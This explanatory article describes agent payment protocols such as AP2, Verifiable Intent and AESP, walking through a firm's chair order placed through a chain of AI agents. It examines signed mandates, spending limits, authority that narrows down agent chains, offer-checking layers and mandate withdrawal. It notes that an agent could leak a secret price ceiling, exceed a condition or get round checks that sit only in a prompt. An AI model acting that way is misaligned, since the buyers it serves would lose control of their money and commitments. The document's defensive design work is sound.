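Google published version 0.1 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for using mandates, in 2025. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), this version mainly covered purchases that the user approves on the spot, and version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made in the user's absence. The mandates' names also changed. Articles about version 0.1 refer to Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, according to documentation from FARIGATE, a system for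 verifying agents' payments. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase of particular goods, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. Each can be open, with conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet, or closed, for one finished order.

### A purchase with the buyer present

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may fill several of them:

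- The shopping agent finds the goods, puts the order together and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen where the buyer approves mandates. A language model may not run it.

Suppose the office manager is available to approve the chairs. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives roughly these steps:

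1. The shopping agent assembles an order with the seller, who signs a checkout, a record of what the order contains.
2. The agent chooses one of the payment methods that the credential provider offers.
3. The agent writes both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, which shows them to the office manager.
4. The office manager approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the hash of the seller's checkout, so nobody can use them for a different order.
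5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller. The seller compares the mandate with the current order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the seller then return signed receipts.

The office manager sees the final order and could notice a total of $7,480, no matter what was lost from one brief to the next. This check works only if the office manager reads the screen and the seller's checkout includes details such as the material and the delivery date.

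### A purchase with the buyer absent

If the office manager can't be there at the end, the agent needs authority in advance:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate with the firm's conditions.
2. The office manager approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
3. The office manager leaves. The agent negotiates, and the seller signs a checkout.
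4. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own private key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the seller. Each recipient verifies the signatures, confirms that the closed mandate belongs to the open one, and checks the order against every constraint.

If the checks succeed, the payment goes ahead as before. AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks, even at a company whose own agent handles the conversation. The code applies the same checks whatever an agent says, whereas an authorisation check that exists only in a prompt depends on the model following it.

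A recipient must also reject any constraint that its software doesn't recognise. The office manager can return after the resulting error to approve the closed mandates, and the order then becomes a purchase with the buyer present.

Before the buyer leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy. This is a backbrief, and the buyer who gave the order hears it. In a longer chain, it would usually go to the procurement agent, which may already have lost one of the buyer's conditions.

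### The chair order as a mandate

Two of the firm's six conditions fit AP2's fields well. The others fit partly or not at all.

| Condition | Closest field | What the field misses |
|---|---|---|
| At most $180 per chair | Maximum payment of $7,200 for exactly 40 items | Individual prices, if the order mixes models |
| Delivery included | The same maximum, because it applies to the final charge | Delivery that the seller bills separately |
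| By 14 March | Latest date for the payment | The delivery date |
| No leather | List of acceptable products | The material itself |
| Keep the ceiling secret | None | What the agent writes to sellers |
| Ask before paying a deposit | None, although a minimum payment can block small deposits | The request for approval |

The credential provider would refuse the offer of $172 plus $15 for delivery per chair because the total, $7,480, exceeds the maximum payment. It would do so whether the error came from the words "around $180" in the brief or from the negotiating agent comparing the wrong numbers. But if the seller charged $6,880 for the chairs and sent a separate invoice for $600, the first payment would pass. An order for 20 chairs at $190 and 20 at $170 would also pass, because it totals exactly $7,200.

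To exclude leather, someone has to turn the ban into a list of permitted product numbers. The seller's software can then reject any product not on the list, but it can't check whether a listed chair is leather. Like the step-by-step brief, the list leaves the agent stuck if the chosen chair sells out.

An agent can easily misuse the date field. If it converts "by 14 March" into a latest payment date, the mandate will look precise but still permit late delivery. The negotiating agent made the same mistake when it ordered on 14 March for delivery in April.

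A deposit of $1,800 is well below the maximum of $7,200. The firm could block it by setting a minimum of, say, $6,000, and anything smaller would then need the office manager's approval. This is a crude substitute for the rule, because it would also block a bargain at $145 per chair and would allow the agent to pay the entire price in advance, which is riskier than paying a deposit.

AP2's design helps somewhat to keep the ceiling secret. The maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the payment network and the payment processor. The seller receives the Checkout Mandate, which doesn't include the price limit. A seller that processes its own payments could learn the maximum, but by then it has already signed the order, so the leak would mostly affect the firm's next purchase. The negotiating agent could still reveal the $180 limit in a message.

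Anyone can add a constraint to AP2 by giving it a unique name, a set of fields and a procedure for checking it. A latest delivery date would be easy to define if sellers included a delivery date in the checkout. Sellers would have to reject orders that used the new constraint until their software recognised it. The deposit rule would be harder, because somebody would have to define which payments count as deposits. Until such constraints exist, the unchecked conditions have to go in the brief, where agents can lose them as they can any other instruction.

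### A valid signature on the wrong text

A valid signature shows which key signed a mandate and that nobody has changed the text since, but the text may still misstate what the firm meant.

AP2 allows a mandate to be signed in two ways. The trusted surface can sign with a credential that belongs to the user, or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. In the second case, the seller relies on the provider's assurance that the office manager approved the purchase.

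The shopping agent works out what the user wants and then writes the mandate, so the meaning of the text depends on the agent's interpretation. The AP2 specification does not cover the details of this step. Converting the firm's message into fields is therefore another rewrite, with the same risks as writing a brief. The firm has a better chance of catching an error here, because a person sees the result before the trusted surface signs it.

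A person could miss a mistake in the units, for example. AP2's table defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and a sample mandate gives $200 as 20000, but the short example for the same field is 100.50. A separate field limits total spending over several payments, and its example is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. An agent that correctly wrote 720000 for a $7,200 limit on a single payment could copy the number into this other field and authorise $720,000, and the signature would still be valid. The error would be obvious on a trusted surface that displayed "$720,000.00", but might not be on one that showed the raw number.

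Aviv and colleagues conclude from their security analysis that valid signatures alone do not ensure a purchase reflects the user's intent when someone has manipulated the information it was based on.

Mandates are still useful after a mistake. In a dispute, the signed mandates, the seller's checkout and the receipts together show what the office manager approved and what the agent bought. They don't include the firm's original message or the agents' briefs, so the firm would have to keep those itself to find out where a condition was lost.

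### Verifiable Intent and AESP

Mastercard has published a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, as an open specification with sample software. Fintech News Singapore reports that Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2, so the two schemes are more complementary than competing.

A copy of the project's overview on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, describes two modes much like AP2's. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the user sets constraints and the agent chooses the products. This mode has three layers of signed records. According to the Legal Context Protocol's website, the card issuer signs the first, which ties the user's identity to a means of payment and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which contains the constraints. The agent adds the third when it creates the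 order.

Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* says that no single participant in the scheme sees the whole record, which is also true of AP2.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency. Software outside the agent runs eight checks on each proposed payment, including a limit per payment, an overall budget and a list of permitted recipients. If a check fails, the request goes to the owner's device for approval.

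One of the eight checks sends the first payment to a new seller for review. A deposit is often that first payment, so this check would probably enforce the firm's deposit rule better than AP2's minimum payment would. However, the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot sign a payment without going through the checks, which whoever installs the system must ensure.

The table compares who maintains each scheme, how far it has been adopted, and how it handles one agent passing authority to another.

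| Scheme | Who maintains it | Use | Passing authority on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google created it; standards work continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body | Public code samples with simulated payments | Possible in principle but outside the current specification |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | Announced for Mastercard's Agent Pay platform | One step, from the user to an agent |
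| AESP | Wang | Working software with 208 software tests | Up to five levels |

There is little evidence from real purchases about any of these schemes. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own AP2 system because no complete public one was available. Mastercard's partners for Verifiable Intent include IBM and Fiserv, but a list of partners doesn't show how many purchases go through. Wang hypothesises that AESP would automatically block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while stopping or querying at most 5 percent of legitimate ones, and sets out a plan for testing this.

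The last column matters most for the chair order, which has three agents. AP2 binds an open mandate to one agent's key. Sharing that key among all three agents would defeat much of its purpose, because nobody could tell from a signature which of them had acted. It would be safer for the procurement agent to hold the key and sign the order once the negotiating agent brings back an offer. The same arrangement would suit Verifiable Intent, whose three layers cover the issuer, the user and one agent. AESP's five levels are enough for the whole chain, but the furniture seller would have to accept cryptocurrency.

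Other schemes also commonly include amounts, payees and dates. Proof's *Delegate Authority* describes a credential with spending caps, permitted recipients or actions, start and end times, and the agent's identity. Each application can define further limits, so the firm could add one for leather or delivery dates if the application's software could check it.

### Authority that can only shrink

If agents do pass authority down a chain, each should have no more than the agent above it. *Bounded Agents* gives a rule for this:

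agent's scope = parent's scope ∩ agent's own role

The symbol ∩ means overlap. An agent may do something only if its parent may do it and its own role allows it. Infrastructure outside the model calculates the overlap, so an agent can't give its subagent extra authority through the brief it writes.

The table applies the rule to the chair order. For the spending limit, the overlap is the lower of the two amounts.

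| | Permitted actions | Permitted sellers | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent's parent | Get quotes, order, pay | A, B, C | $7,200 |
| Procurement agent's role | Get quotes, order, pay, cancel | A, B, C, D | $10,000 |
| **Procurement agent's scope** | Get quotes, order, pay | A, B, C | $7,200 |
| Negotiating agent's role | Get quotes, order | B, C, E | $6,800 |
| **Negotiating agent's scope** | Get quotes, order | B, C | $6,800 |

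The negotiating agent's role allows it to buy from seller E, but it can't because its parent has no authority to buy there. It also can't make any payments, including deposits.

A spending limit needs a further rule, because several agents might each stay within their own limits and together exceed their parent's. In *Bounded Agents*, what an agent uses up counts against the whole chain. The paper's budgets cover risk and computing cost, but the same accounting works for money:

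available = the lower of (agent's limit − its own spending) and (parent's limit − all spending under the parent)

Suppose the procurement agent has $7,200 and asks two negotiating agents to buy 20 chairs each, with a limit of $3,800 per agent. One of them spends $3,700, which leaves $3,500 of the procurement agent's budget. The other finds 20 chairs for $3,600. This is within its own limit, but the software refuses the order because the total would be $7,300. If it finds 20 chairs for $3,500, the order goes through.

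The software has to reserve the money before each payment. Otherwise both agents could see $7,200 available at the same moment and spend $3,700 each. The firm would also need a separate check for the limit per chair, since the budget alone would allow an agent to buy 20 chairs for $3,700, or $185 each.

AP2's verification rules would have a similar effect if a later version allowed longer chains, because a closed mandate must satisfy the constraints in every open mandate above it. If the firm set a limit of $7,200, the procurement agent could lower it to $6,800, but if the agent entered $9,000 by mistake, the firm's limit would still apply. The current version doesn't allow a firm to split an open Checkout Mandate across several orders, so the two negotiating agents would each need their own mandate, plus shared accounting.

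Narrowing can lock in a limit that an earlier agent set too low, and it can also block necessary work. In *MasDrift*, the policies that agents narrowed for themselves blocked many of the calls that the tasks required. In *Bounded Agents*, a measure of completed work fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. These losses are smaller than the worst in *MasDrift*, perhaps because software calculated the overlap, but the tests differed in too many other ways to establish this.

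The rule also works only for conditions that software can compare. Software can find the overlap between two lists of sellers, but not the overlap between "no leather" and "preferably natural materials".

### Checking offers as well as payments

A limit on payments takes effect only at the time of payment. If the negotiating agent told a seller "we accept $187", the software would refuse the payment, but the firm might still have to argue about whether it had agreed to buy. Software can prevent this by checking each offer before the agent sends it.

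Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, describe such a system for a buyer that negotiates with several sellers at once. A planning program decides how many agents to use and sets one price cap for all of them. Each agent proposes its next move in a structured form, and the software sends it only if two conditions hold:

pᵢ ≤ b and x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the price that agent i proposes and b is the cap. Each x is 1 if the buyer commits to that agent's seller and 0 otherwise, and the buyer can commit to only one of the m sellers.

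The limit of one purchase is important because more than one seller may accept. Suppose five agents each offer $170 per chair and each seller has an independent 40 percent chance of accepting. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one seller accepts and a 66 percent chance that at least two do. On average there is slightly more than one surplus acceptance, which would mean about 43 unwanted chairs. Software can stop the firm from confirming a second order, but Xu and Zhu acknowledge that canceling some near-simultaneous agreements will still cost money or damage goodwill.

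Researchers tested the planner in simulated markets and left the engineering of the enforcement layer to others. The strongest negotiating models would rarely need such a layer, since they almost never exceed a limit they receive. It would help most when the limit in the brief is wrong, provided the layer gets its cap directly from the firm. The layer also has to receive the full delivered price. If the agent enters $172 and mentions the $15 for delivery only in its message, the offer will pass even if the $187 total exceeds the cap.

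### When the limit changes during a negotiation

A mandate can also be out of date before it expires. Suppose a buyer signs an open mandate at 10:00 that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on equipment until 18:00. At noon, the buyer cuts the agent's authority to $10,000. At 13:00, the agent agrees on a price of $15,000 and presents the morning's mandate. The mandate passes every check because the signature is valid, the text is unchanged, it hasn't expired and the price is below the mandate's maximum. The buyer therefore pays $5,000 more than it now allows.

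Telling the agent about the new limit might prevent this, but the message could arrive late or get lost. Signing a second mandate for $10,000 doesn't cancel the first. Under AP2, the shopping agent chooses which existing mandate to use, and the seller and credential provider see only the mandates it presents. The protocol recommends that users be able to manage their active mandates, but it has no procedure for notifying sellers or payment providers that a mandate is no longer valid.

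AP2's main protection is a short mandate lifetime. It recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, and its sample mandates last one hour. If the buyer had used one-hour mandates, the agent could have held a $20,000 mandate until 13:00 at the latest. But an eight-hour negotiation would need eight approvals, and people who approve the same screen every hour may stop reading it. For a slow negotiation, the buyer would do better to let the agent bargain without a mandate and sign one when the agent has an offer.

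The alternative is to look up the current limit at payment. AESP keeps its rules and spending totals where the agent can't change them, and the owner can freeze an agent at any time. Raising a limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint, which makes sense because an unauthorised increase could do much more damage than an unauthorised cut.

Limits further down the chain also need to be recalculated at every payment. If the buyer cuts the original limit from $20,000 to $10,000 after the procurement agent has passed on $18,000 of it, a negotiating agent with its own signed copy still has a limit of $18,000. If the software applies the lower of the two limits at every payment, the negotiating agent's limit falls to $10,000 as soon as the buyer changes the original.

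The buyer can have its own agents consult its records, but it can't make other companies do so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes more generally between systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems in which agents from several organisations depend on shared rules, and the open internet, where there may be no common authority. A buyer that hires another company's negotiating agent should therefore agree with that company in advance on how it will withdraw a mandate and how quickly the withdrawal will take effect.

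Even immediate withdrawal wouldn't undo a deal the agent had already made. If the agent had accepted the $15,000 price at 11:50, ten minutes before its limit was lowered, it would have acted within its authority. The lower limit could then block the payment, but the buyer might still owe the seller the money.
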